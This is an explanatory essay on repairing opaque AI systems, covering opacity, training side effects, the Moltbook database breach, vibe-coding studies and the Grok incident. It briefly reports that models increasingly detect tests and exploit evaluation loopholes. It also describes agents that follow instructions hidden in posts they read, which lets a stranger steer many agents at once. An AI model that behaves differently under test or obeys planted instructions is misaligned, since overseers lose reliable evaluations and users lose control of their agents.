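# Repairing an AI system its creator cannot read

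## What an AI system is made of, and who can read it

Repairing an AI system means changing it so that it stops doing something its makers do not want. In ordinary software, a programmer reads the program, finds the faulty instruction and rewrites it. A programmer has much less to read in a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. Most of the chatbot's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that were set by training, not chosen one by one by a person. The company that trained the model can copy and change these numbers, but it cannot read them the way a programmer reads a program. Companies still repair such systems, mostly by watching what a system does, changing something that should influence it, and watching again.

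### The parts and the people

Program code is the part of an AI system that resembles ordinary software. It includes the web page where a person types, the database behind it, the routines that run the model, and the separate programs that trained it. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as layers of simple, connected processing units. Each weight is the strength of one connection, and during training an algorithm adjusts these strengths when the model makes mistakes.

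A system prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary prose that goes before every conversation, such as "be polite", "discuss only our products" or "never give legal advice". Training data are the texts, images and other examples used to set the model's weights. Reward signals are the scores developers give a model's outputs during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

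The model is only one part of an AI system. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

The model developer is the organisation that trains the model. The builder is whoever puts a system together for others to use, with or without technical training. The user is a person who uses the finished system and had no part in making it. OpenAI is both developer and builder of ChatGPT, but the developer and builder are often different organisations. For example, a company that designs a customer-service chatbot may rent the model from another company and never hold its weights. The builder's software sends text to the model and gets text back through a connection called an API.

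| Part | Who can usually see it | Who could understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | The builder, for the application; the model developer, for the training code | A trained programmer |
| Weights | The model developer, and anyone else if the developer publishes them | Nobody, in the sense in which a programmer understands code |
| System prompt | Whoever wrote it; users only if the builder publishes it | Anyone who reads the language |
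| Training data | The model developer | Anyone, a document at a time; nobody, as a whole |
| Reward signals | The model developer | A programmer, if the score comes from a simple rule; otherwise perhaps nobody |

Being able to see part of an AI system has little to do with understanding it. API access was the most common form of release among the models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), and developers rarely shared their training code. But many developers publish their models' weights. Eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had downloadable weights, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Anyone with enough storage can keep a copy of these weights, but that won't help them understand the model.

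Training data, by contrast, is easy to read, since it consists of things like forum posts and news articles, but developers mostly keep the collection private. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) could find no European summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March. Four of the five summaries they did find, most of them from small open projects, met their standard. OpenAI has since described its data under the Californian law, but an outsider could have guessed roughly what the description contains. According to Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates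 Hide*, it lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data.

Developers do not reliably know what is in their training data. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, spent two years examining leading developers and found that many did not sufficiently understand whether their datasets contained personal data, according to the National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. A model may train on trillions of examples, more than any staff could read.

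The system prompt is the only part that nearly anyone could check if given access. It shows only what the builder asked for, so a reader has to run the model to see how it responds. Reward signals vary more in how easy they are to read. A rule that awards a point for the correct answer to a maths problem may take a few lines of code. When the score is supposed to reflect what people like, developers commonly train a second network to predict human ratings, so the reward is computed by a set of weights.

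Whether someone is "technical" depends on which part of an AI system is in question. A nurse who writes the system prompt for a hospital's appointment chatbot may be the best judge in the building of whether its instructions are right, yet be unable to follow a line of the booking software. The programmer who maintains that software doesn't know which symptoms should send a patient to the emergency department. Which of them is the expert on a fault depends on where it is, and neither is if the fault is in the weights.

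### Three kinds of opacity

People call such systems black boxes, a phrase that covers several problems. Jenna Burrell separated three in a 2016 paper on how the machine "thinks". The first is secrecy, when a company or a state conceals how its system works. The second is lack of technical training, when the code is available but the person looking at it cannot read it. The third comes from the scale of machine learning and the kind of mathematics it uses. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of AI in medicine, calls this third problem "cognitive mismatch" and quotes Burrell on the gap between optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation". Training searches for numbers that lower an error, without favouring numbers that a person could put into words.

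Burrell distinguished the three kinds of opacity because they call for different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies this point to the regulation of AI. Disclosure cures secrecy. Lack of training can be remedied by taking a course or hiring someone with the right skills. If a builder who cannot read code hires an excellent machine-learning engineer to read the application and explain it, that opacity is gone for practical purposes, because the knowledge already existed and the builder could pay for it.

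Now the builder asks why the chatbot turns curt with customers who mention a refund. An engineer with the weights can write out every multiplication and addition that led to one curt reply. That record will be complete and correct, but it will run to billions of operations, none of which visibly shows why the word "refund" led to a curt reply. Hiring a better engineer does not help, since even the people who trained the model know the rule by which training changes the weights but not what the weights have come to encode. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) relates that the philosopher Florian Boge calls this second gap "w-opacity", which concerns *what* a network learns rather than *how* it learns.

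A public consortium in Switzerland trained a language model and, Mozilla reports, released the weights, the data and the training code together. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the consortium's data summary top marks. The model is close to a controlled case because secrecy cannot explain why its weights are hard to read. Any university has staff who can read the code, but the weights are no more legible than those of a closed model.

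Nobody can currently read a whole large model, regardless of money or training. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats opacity as a structural and enduring property of models with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters (mostly weights). *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classes large language models as opaque in principle as well as in practice. Nobody has shown that they are opaque in principle, and researchers can already pick out some readable structure in a large model, as the audit described later shows.

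Burrell was writing about systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, and some of her remedies suit those better than they suit a chatbot. Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* of the paper lists one such remedy, which is to simplify a model by keeping only the features that matter to its decision. That is sensible for a credit score, but hard to imagine for a system that must answer questions on anything. The summary also lists a remedy that has aged better, which is to look for discriminatory effects in a system's decisions without concern for how or why the system reached them. Much of the repair work on large models now takes a similar approach.

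### Why a fault in the weights has no line

A hypothetical ticket website should give a discount to everyone aged 65 or over, but a 65-year-old complains of paying full price. A programmer searches the code for the discount and finds the condition "age greater than 65" instead of "age 65 or greater". The fault is in a single line that somebody wrote for a purpose, and its wording shows what that purpose was. The programmer can tell before running anything that the correction will affect only customers aged exactly 65.

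Some faults in code come from two correct pieces that work badly together, and some come from a missing line. But the programmer can usually reason from the symptom back to a place in the code.

With the curt chatbot there is no place to reason back to. No one put a weight into the model for the purpose of handling refunds. A single reply draws on an enormous number of weights at once, and each of those weights also takes part in replies about cooking, tax law and Portuguese grammar. A weight carries no name or comment, only a value such as 0.0173. Someone who changed it by hand would have little idea what else would change. (Researchers have worked out how to calculate direct edits for single stored facts, with mixed results that come up near the end.)

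Even reproducing the fault, usually the first step, gets harder. Language models generate text partly at random, and Help Net Security notes that outputs may also vary with context, phrasing and interaction history, which makes incidents hard for teams to reproduce and analyse. The 65-year-old pays full price every time, whereas a customer who mentions a refund may get a curt reply one time in twenty.

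### How training repairs without understanding

Training can still correct a fault that nobody has located. A model with just two weights can illustrate how this works and what goes wrong.

Let the model be a spam filter. It looks at two things in an email: whether the word "prize" occurs (first input, 1 for yes and 0 for no) and whether there is a link (second input, likewise). Its score is each weight times its input, added up:

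score = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

A score near 1 means spam and a score near 0 means an honest message. Training has left the weights at (0.8, 0.1).

Email A comes from a school announcing its prize-giving. It contains the word but no link, so its inputs are (1, 0) and its score is 0.8, when it should be 0. Email B is a scam that contains both the word and a link, so its inputs are (1, 1), and the filter correctly scores it 0.9.

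To repair the mistake on A, a developer picks a measure of how wrong the score is. A common choice is half the squared error, here ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. Calculus then gives the direction in which to push each weight so that this quantity falls fastest. For half the squared error the answer is short: the slope for each weight is the error times that weight's input. The developer subtracts a fraction of the slope, called the learning rate, from the weight. At a rate of 0.5:

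w₁ becomes 0.8 − 0.5 × (0.8 × 1) = 0.4

w₂ becomes 0.1 − 0.5 × (0.8 × 0) = 0.1

The weights are now (0.4, 0.1) and the school's email scores 0.4, so the error has halved. The procedure needed an input, the right answer and some arithmetic. Nobody had to ask what the first weight stood for or why it was so high. The same procedure runs on a model with a hundred billion weights.

The repaired filter gives email B, the swindle, a score of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, down from a correct 0.9. This is a side effect, a change in behaviour that a repair caused and nobody asked for. Nothing in the calculation for A showed that it would happen. More training on A makes it worse, since each step halves the first weight again until A scores almost 0 and B scores 0.1.

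Training on both emails together works for A and B, since repeated steps bring the weights to (0, 0.9), which give A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.9. But these weights also give 0.9 to an email C that has a link and no "prize", inputs (0, 1), which might be a colleague sending a map.

| Email | Original weights (0.8, 0.1) | One step on A (0.4, 0.1) | Many steps on A (0, 0.1) | Many steps on A and B (0, 0.9) |
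|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "prize", no link | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B: "prize" and link | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C: link, no "prize" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The filter now treats every message with a link as spam. This was unavoidable in such a small model, because C's score always equals B's score minus A's, so setting A to 0 and B to 0.9 also sets C to 0.9. In a large model, very many settings of the weights would give the right result on everything the developer checked. Training produces one of these settings, and they differ on things the developer did not check.

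Similar trade-offs occur in full-sized systems. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites recent research in which improving safety reduced accuracy and improving privacy reduced fairness. The arithmetic above does not prove that the same mechanism was at work there, but it does show that two inputs sharing a weight are enough to produce a side effect, even with no bug in the training procedure and no carelessness by the developer.

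### The indirect repairs, and why each needs a test

Starting again is rarely an option. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months. Builders and developers work on what they already have, and five sorts of repair come up again and again:

- A builder can write new instructions into the system prompt and leave the weights alone.
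- A builder or developer can add an output filter, a separate check that blocks unwanted replies before they reach the user.
- A developer can roll back, which means replacing the faulty version with an earlier one.
- A developer can change the rewards or the data and then train the model again under the new conditions.
- A developer can fine-tune, that is, train the already trained model further on a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour it wants.

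None of these repairs requires finding the cause of the fault inside the model, which makes them very convenient but harder to check. The programmer who corrected the age condition had good reason to be confident before running the site, because the text of the correction showed what it would do. An indirect repair provides no such text, so the only way to learn whether it worked is a behavioural test, which means giving the system chosen inputs and judging its outputs without looking inside.

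A new instruction may be clear to people and still fail to change the system's replies, or it may change them in conversations it wasn't meant for. A filter may miss a reworded insult or block a harmless message that resembles one. New rewards make high-scoring outputs more likely, including outputs that score well for a reason the developer overlooked. Fine-tuning can affect a real model the way the school's email affected the spam filter.

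Rollback also requires checking, even though the earlier version has a record. That version may have had the new fault without anyone noticing. It also had faults of its own, which is presumably why someone replaced it, and the builder's code and instructions may have changed since.

A held-out test is a behavioural test unlike anything used to make the repair, and it is the only kind that gives much reason to expect good behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. If the developer of the spam filter trains it on email A and then tests it on email A, a good result shows only that the training changed how the filter handles that email. Email B is a better test after the first repair, but it is useless after the second, which trains on email B too. Email C, which neither repair used, would have exposed the problem. Each input also needs many runs, because replies vary from one run to the next.

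Developers can unintentionally make a held-out test unreliable by using it repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues write that developers typically alternate between further training and testing until the results meet their specification. After enough rounds, they have in effect selected the model for its scores on those particular tests, even if no test question entered the training data. Test questions also sometimes end up in the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen large developers on their openness and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. An outsider who reads that a repaired model passed a test therefore often cannot tell whether the test was held out.

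Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. The spam filter gave an email the same score in testing as in real use. A developer can't assume that a large language model will be as consistent, so even a clean result on a well-designed held-out test may show only how the model behaves in tests.

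## Moltbook, a website whose founder wrote none of its code

A builder can fail to understand a system even when all of it is ordinary program code. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with other software, such as websites and calendars. The agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. It opened on 28 January 2026 and was famous within days. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, announced on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. He said that he had a vision for the technical architecture and that AI did the rest.

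People call this vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI and judging the result by running it rather than reading the code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the phrase in February 2025 for a style in which programmers "forget that the code even exists", according to *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026).

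It is unclear whether Schlicht could have read Moltbook's code. *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he worked on the launch of Hulu in 2007, joined the video-streaming company Ustream in 2008, and stayed for years after IBM bought it. His current company, Octane AI, sells AI agents to online shops. An agent he named Clawd Clawderberg built Moltbook on his instructions. None of this shows whether he can program. He may have lacked the training, which is the second of Burrell's three kinds of opacity, or he may not have looked at the code.

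### The missing rule

On 31 January, researchers at Wiz, a security firm, browsed Moltbook as ordinary visitors would and within minutes found a way to read and change its entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* traces the fault to a single setting.

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a service that provides ready-made databases. A database is a collection of tables, much like spreadsheets. Moltbook's had a table for agents, with a row for each agent, and others for their human owners, private messages, and so on. When somebody opens the site, the page in their browser requests data from the database and sends a key with the request. Anyone who inspects the page can copy this key. Supabase designed it that way, and the key is harmless as long as the builder has also set up row-level security, the rules that set who may see or change each row. For example, a rule might let only an agent's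 owner read that agent's messages.

A public key like Moltbook's is safe to publish if access rules limit what it can be used for. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone could use the key to access everything.

Wiz could read 1.5 million access tokens, each of which lets whoever holds it post as one of the site's agents. It could also read about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained passwords for unrelated services. Strangers could edit any post on the site, which Wiz considered a greater danger than the leak. Agents may follow instructions hidden in the posts they read, so a stranger who rewrote a popular post might have steered thousands of agents at once.

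Nothing on the site would have looked wrong to Schlicht, since posts appeared and votes added up. A missing access rule doesn't make any page fail. If anything, it makes failures rarer, because the database never rejects a request. Vibe coders judge software by running it, which could reveal this fault only if someone tried to do something that should have been impossible. The membership figures were misleading for a similar reason. Moltbook showed 1.5 million registered agents, but only the database showed that about 17,000 people owned them. The site didn't limit registrations and couldn't tell an agent from a person with a script.

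Jameson O'Reilly, an independent security researcher, separately discovered the same vulnerability, and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* made it public. The outlet's reporters confirmed it by altering O'Reilly's Moltbook account with his permission, according to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*.

### The repair by the clock

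Wiz messaged Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and sent details of the fault eighteen minutes later. The repair was complete just under three hours after that.

| Time (UTC) | What Wiz reported or discovered | What Moltbook closed |
|---|---|---|
| 22:06 | Strangers can read the table of agents | |
| 23:29 | | Tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 00:13 | | Tables of private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
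| 00:31 | Strangers can still change posts | |
| 00:44 | | Changes by strangers |
| 00:50 | Three more tables are open | |
| 01:00 | | All remaining tables |

The first fix stopped strangers from reading the database table that Wiz had reported. Someone who repeated the original test at 23:29 would have concluded that the repair had worked. But private messages stayed exposed for another 44 minutes, strangers could still tamper with posts for 75, and the last tables stayed open for 91.

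Wiz found the later openings because it kept testing after showing that it could read data. It next tried to write data, and managed to change the text of an existing post. After the third fix, it tried to change the post back and could not. That failure was good evidence that the fix worked, though it left Wiz's test message on the site until Moltbook's staff deleted it some hours later.

Wiz searched for tables that no one had mentioned by querying names that did not exist, which returned error messages hinting at real table names. It also used a query feature that lists a database's contents. One of the last three tables held 29,631 email addresses of people who had signed up early for a planned product. These probably explain why Wiz gives 35,000 addresses while some press reports, such as Mediafax's *Meta achiziționează Moltbook pentru a accelera dezvoltarea agenților AI*, give just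 over 6,000.

Wiz's later attempts were held-out tests, since they tried things unlike the fault that prompted the repair. There was also a quicker way to check, which isn't available for a fault in a model's weights. A database has a finite list of tables, and each table either has access rules or does not. Anyone with the right training could have gone through the whole list at 22:06 and closed every opening together. Instead, the repair went roughly table by table, and outsiders found the remaining openings.

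Closing the database could not undo any copying that had already happened, so Moltbook went offline for a time and reset every agent's token, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. It could not reset the OpenAI keys that some agents had pasted into private messages. Only the keys' owners could do that, if they knew the keys had been exposed. Meta acquired Moltbook despite the breach, confirming on 10 March both the purchase and the hiring of Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr.

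### Whether people who can code check more

An experienced programmer might not have caught the missing rule either. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe-code: 54 with no programming background, 54 novices and 54 professional developers. The respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

The researchers found no significant difference between the groups' opinions on six statements about the quality of AI-written code. The typical respondent in every group agreed, with a median rating of 4, that such code is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed. People who cannot program seem to know in a general way that the code may be bad.

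Non-developers agreed more than professionals that when something breaks, they send the AI another request instead of debugging by hand (median 4 against 3), and that they sometimes give up because they can't understand the code (4 against 2, with novices at 3). About 45 per cent of professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it. The only respondents who reported never checking it were non-developers.

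The groups differed on only two of the seven checking and debugging habits that Fawzy and colleagues asked about. Respondents in all three groups claimed to test or review the code carefully, with a median of 4, and also tended to run it once to see whether it worked. Being a professional no longer predicted the answers once the researchers accounted for how long people had used vibe coding and how many hours a week they spent coding with and without it. Those who spent more hours coding unaided checked more often and re-asked less.

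These answers are self-reported, so respondents may overstate their diligence. Professionals may also take "reviewing carefully" to mean reading the code, while people who cannot read code may take it to mean clicking through the pages. The sorting into groups was a little unstable too. Of the 96 people whom the researchers could match to an earlier questionnaire, a quarter had put themselves in a different group four weeks before, and they mostly moved towards the middle one. The biggest limit for a case like Moltbook is that the researchers asked whether code is fragile or hides problems, but not about security in particular. A builder can agree that AI-written code is often flawed and still not know that databases need access rules.

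To measure performance directly, Thorgeirsson and colleagues gave 100 students in Zurich three tasks. The students described small graphical web applications to an AI and refined them by trying them out. The platform hid all the code, even blurring the model's output as it appeared. The students also took tests of computer science, writing and general reasoning.

Success at vibe coding correlated with computer-science scores at 0.39 and with writing scores at 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Both correlations are moderate at best, and the two scores together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in results. When the researchers controlled for general reasoning, the correlation for computer science fell to 0.28 but remained statistically significant. The correlation for writing fell to 0.19, which could be due to chance.

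Computer science helped even though nobody could see any code, which is odd. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that training in the subject may teach people to break a problem into parts and specify exactly what a program should do, skills that would also help with vibe coding. Their study is correlational, so it cannot establish this.

The study is less useful for understanding faults like Moltbook's, which did not affect the site's visible behaviour. Every student had taken an introductory computing course, so none were complete beginners. The applications were single web pages with no database, and a grader scored each one against a list of core features fixed in advance. The scores show which students were good at getting visible behaviour right, but a student could have earned full marks for an application that would be dangerous to put online.

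### When the builder cannot use what comes back

Builders who don't read code also run into faults they can see but cannot repair. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) examined eighteen public accounts by people whose AI tools had produced something other than what they wanted. Thirteen of the accounts concerned making software.

Colban began with no programming experience and rebuilt her application three times. The first rebuild came after she asked the AI tool to add an email service. The tool added it, but as a side effect it also installed a second login system, which conflicted with the one the application already had. The duplicate was visible in the project's files, but Colban could not read them, so she could neither find the cause nor tell the tool what to remove, and she started again. Over the three attempts she learned to recognise common errors and to use version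 control, which saves earlier states of a project so that a builder can return to them. The third version worked, but Sato found no sign that she had become able to diagnose faults.

Sajor is a builder with a background in graphic design whose developer friends reviewed her code. One recommended more descriptive names for certain elements, and the AI tool made the change when she passed this on. Another commented that the styling was "inlined", meaning mixed in with the page's content instead of kept in a separate place. She could not tell whether the problem lay in the code or in how she had uploaded it, and the comment led to no change. She could forward the first suggestion as it stood, but the second required a judgement she was not equipped to make.

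Builders who can read code also run into side effects. Zimin, a development manager, asked for icons beside the files in his application, but the icons did not appear and the file preview stopped working. Repairing the preview then removed the line numbers. Sato found similar trouble in eight of the thirteen software accounts: a correction that later vanished, a repair that broke something else, a change nobody had requested, or a builder who gave up and started over.

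Some corrections worked at once, and Sato argues that each of these stated a checkable condition, one that anyone could use to judge the next version without asking the builder for more information. Guilizzoni, who founded a company that makes design software, described a screen in words six times without success. He then attached a sketch showing which columns went where, and got a satisfactory result within two more attempts. Another person sent a picture of a game board, which showed a situation but not what should be true of it, and the system could not use it reliably, so the sketch did not work simply because it was a picture. Valko, who described his programming ability as very low, had repeatedly failed to get one defect repaired. When he asked for a fix together with a test that would confirm it, the defect went away. Sajor, by contrast, kept pasting in error messages. An error message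 shows that something failed but not what success would look like, so the model has to guess.

Later versions may drop even a condition that the creator can check. Elgali told his tool to store amounts of money as whole numbers, and the next version did so, but a later one dropped the rule. He noticed only because fractions of a unit began to appear on the screen. One possible explanation is that a later request for something else is enough to make a model drop the rule. Sato tested this on two commercial models, and the rule survived in all 23 trials that he could judge. Those trials used one small file and a few messages, while the accounts describe projects with many files and far longer histories, so the cause is still unknown.

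Sato is rightly cautious about his evidence. He describes the inability to use a correct answer as a candidate for further study. It rests on two clear cases, Colban's and Sajor's, which the builders themselves reported afterward. He chose the accounts deliberately rather than at random, and did nearly all the coding of them himself. A second analyst independently applied his definition of a checkable condition to some of the cases, but both analysts could see how each attempt had turned out when they classified it, which makes it easy to conclude in hindsight that the successful requests were the clear ones. People who publish detailed accounts of their repairs are also probably better at keeping track of them than those who don't.

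### Letting an AI read the code

A builder who cannot read the code could have an AI read it instead. This is a serious option because row-level security is a documented feature of a popular product, and any competent reader of the code can tell whether a rule is missing. A model could presumably do this check for much less than a programmer would charge.

Schlicht may have planned to leave the repair to an AI. O'Reilly told 404 Media that when he offered to help close the hole, Schlicht answered, "I'm just going to give everything to AI", and asked him to send whatever he had. If O'Reilly's recollection of this private exchange is accurate, an AI probably helped write the fixes. The first fix left openings that people outside the company had to find.

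Wiz, which sells security products and so has an interest in the matter, said that AI tools did not yet reason about access controls for a builder. That judgement concerned what the tools of early 2026 did without being asked, and they have improved quickly since. A model might well have found the missing rule if told to look for it, but a builder who has never heard of such rules would find it hard to know to ask.

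Fawzy and colleagues' survey suggests that people already routinely make vague requests for review. Respondents in all three groups agreed, with a median of 4, that they ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes. Non-developers do this about as much as professionals, yet they still gave up more often on code they did not understand. The survey did not measure the quality of the AI's reviews, so it cannot show that they fail, only that this difference remains even when reviews are available.

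Sato's accounts are mixed. Valko's request for a fix with a test attached succeeded, and he later released his application to the public. Another builder set up a process to feed AI-written critiques back into the tool but still reported repairs that broke other things, though only a summary of that case survives. Sajor's tool explained its own fix to her, but the explanation didn't help because she couldn't code. An AI reviewer that wrote "the styling is inlined" would have helped her no more than her friend did.

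Neither Wiz nor Fawzy and colleagues nor Sato measured how often an AI reviewer catches a serious fault or how often it passes a bad repair, so the case for relying on one is unproven. Even a very good reviewer only gives the builder a report to act on, and a builder who cannot read the code has no independent way to check whether a report that "everything is secure" is correct.

One way to make the builder less dependent on that report is to remove the need to ask. Wiz proposes that AI tools turn on row-level security by default when they create a database, and that hosting services scan for unsafe settings before a site goes live. Another way is to ask for a result that a layperson can check. Clicking around Moltbook would not have been enough, because Wiz bypassed the pages and sent requests directly to the database. An AI can also send such requests, so a builder could tell it to act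 as a stranger who has only the public key, try to read and change every table, and list the outcome for each one.

Anyone can understand a list like that and see that private messages should not be marked "readable by strangers". The builder still has to trust that the list is complete, and the first fix, at 23:29, was incomplete. It would help if someone who had no part in building the site, or another AI system that had none, drew up the list.

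## Correcting a chatbot through its instructions

Predicting what a model will do with a system prompt is harder than reading the prompt. Participants in a small 2023 study learned this while working on a recipe chatbot, and the AI company xAI learned it publicly two years later. The prompt looks like the easiest part of an AI system to repair because even a builder who could never have checked Moltbook's database rules can read every word of it.

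### Ten people and a recipe chatbot

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked ten people without AI training to improve a chatbot that talks a cook through a recipe. The researchers built a tool, BotDesigner, that let participants write instructions for GPT-3, a language model from the generation before ChatGPT, and then chat with the resulting chatbot. Participants could also collect conversations that had gone wrong and test new instructions on them to see whether the change fixed the mistakes.

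That gave the participants a ready-made way to test systematically, but they worked by trial and error. They chatted with the bot as if they were cooking until it gave an unhelpful reply, then changed the prompt to fix that reply. If the next one was better, they tended to treat the problem as solved. Some made the opposite mistake and decided after one failed instruction that the bot couldn't do what they wanted.

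One good reply after a change to the instructions is very weak evidence that the change worked, because replies vary from run to run. Suppose a chatbot gives a curt reply to one refund request in twenty. If its builder adds "be patient with refunds" and tries it once, the reply will be polite 95 times in 100 even if the new line has no effect. The chance of n polite replies in a row from an unrepaired bot is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent, a common threshold for ruling out luck, at n = 59. The builder would therefore need 59 polite replies in a row, and these would cover only the kinds of refund request the builder had thought to try.

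The participants also carried over habits from instructing people. They worded requests politely and preferred to explain what they wanted rather than give the bot sample replies, although samples often worked better with GPT-3. Explaining makes sense with a human assistant, who can work out what "be more encouraging" involves. A person also knows a lot about when an instruction shouldn't apply without being told, and a builder can easily assume that a chatbot will too.

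Ten participants are too few to show how common these habits are, and the researchers did not compare them with experts. The study also used GPT-3, a now outdated model that often failed to follow even a clear instruction, so some of the participants' trouble came from the model rather than their methods.

### What better models have changed

Current models follow plain instructions far more reliably than earlier ones. The 2025 and 2026 studies described here did not repeat the recipe task on a current model, but they suggest that people still have trouble writing the instructions. Subramonyam and colleagues found in 2025 that people without AI expertise often edit a prompt with a single interaction in mind, so they have little idea how the bot will behave in others.

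Studies of vibe coders by Thorgeirsson and colleagues and by Sato support the same conclusion. The coders' success with modern tools still varied with their skills and with how they worded their requests. Even a better model has to guess what an unclear request means.

How people add corrections also matters. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave leading models the same tasks both in one complete message and in pieces spread over several messages. Average performance was 39 per cent lower when the tasks were split up. Someone who adds a remark after each disappointing reply is also giving instructions in pieces. A builder can avoid some of this loss by combining the corrections in one new prompt, though that prompt then needs testing as a whole.

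A model that follows instructions more reliably will also follow a badly chosen instruction more reliably.

### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On X, the social network Musk also owns, people can tag Grok's account in a post and get a public reply. On 8 July 2025 the account posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In some cases nobody had asked for such content, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), which quotes much of the explanation xAI published a few days later.

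xAI is both the model developer and the builder, so it had access to everything: the weights, the program code and the prompt. It traced the fault to an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed code that ran before the model and helped assemble the text that the model received. By mistake, it added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired but not deleted.

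Grok had eleven instructions, several of them about how to write replies. It was to use the language of the post, leave out links, avoid obvious remarks and make clear when it was guessing. Others described a personality that was "maximally based", extremely sceptical and unwilling to defer to mainstream authority or media.

Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating. xAI switched the bot off on X at about 3.13 that afternoon, roughly sixteen hours after the update. The company usually tests the bot's prompt against a range of X users before a release. xAI did not say whether this update bypassed those tests or the tests missed the problem.

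Part of the fault was an ordinary bug in code that added text it should not have. A programmer could find and remove that code, much like the wrong age condition on the ticket website. But the bug doesn't explain why those particular sentences produced praise for Hitler. xAI's staff could read all eleven instructions, which the company had presumably once thought suitable for the public, and they ran experiments to find out which ones caused the praise.

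### Removing one line at a time

The method is called ablation, a word borrowed from surgery, where it means removing tissue. An experimenter takes out one part of a system, leaves everything else alone and measures what changes. For a prompt, it works like this:

1. Collect inputs that set off the fault, such as the posts and threads that drew antisemitic replies.
2. Run the full prompt on all of them, many times over, and count the bad replies. This gives a baseline.
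3. Delete one instruction, run the same inputs the same number of times and count again.
4. Put that instruction back, delete the next one and repeat until every line has had its turn.
5. Compare each count with the baseline. A large drop means that the missing line was contributing to the fault.

The table shows how this might turn out for an invented prompt with three lines.

| Version of the prompt | Offensive replies per 1,000 |
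|---|---|
| All three lines | 60 |
| Without "be blunt" | 20 |
| Without "match the tone of the thread" | 15 |
| Without "reply in the user's language" | 61 |
| Without "be blunt" and "match the tone of the thread" | 1 |

The line about language makes no difference, since the gap between 60 and 61 is no larger than chance would produce. Each of the other two lines contributes to the fault, which nearly disappears only when both are deleted. An experimenter who stopped after deleting "be blunt" would have cut the offensive replies by two-thirds and might have thought the fault was fixed.

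Deleting one line at a time can also fail to identify the cause of a fault. Suppose the prompt contained both "match the tone of the thread" and "write the way the other people in the thread write". If either line alone is enough to cause the fault, deleting just one leaves the count at 60, and neither line appears responsible. The experimenter can detect this by deleting lines in pairs, or by starting from an empty prompt and adding lines one at a time. But the number of possible tests grows quickly, since eleven instructions allow 11 single deletions, 55 pairs and 2,048 combinations in total.

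xAI wrote that it had conducted "multiple ablations and experiments" and had found three lines responsible. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. A sensible editor would see nothing wrong with the instruction to match the tone. It produces a friendly reply in a thread about football, but it produces more slurs in a thread already full of them. A human employee told to match customers' tone would know to make an exception for slurs, and the recipe chatbot's designers were used to relying on that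 kind of unspoken knowledge.

Ablation identified these lines without anyone looking inside the model. It can show that a line contributes to a fault with these weights and inputs, but not how. xAI did not publish the number of runs or the rate of bad replies for each version, so outsiders can't verify the result.

### Whether xAI blamed the right thing

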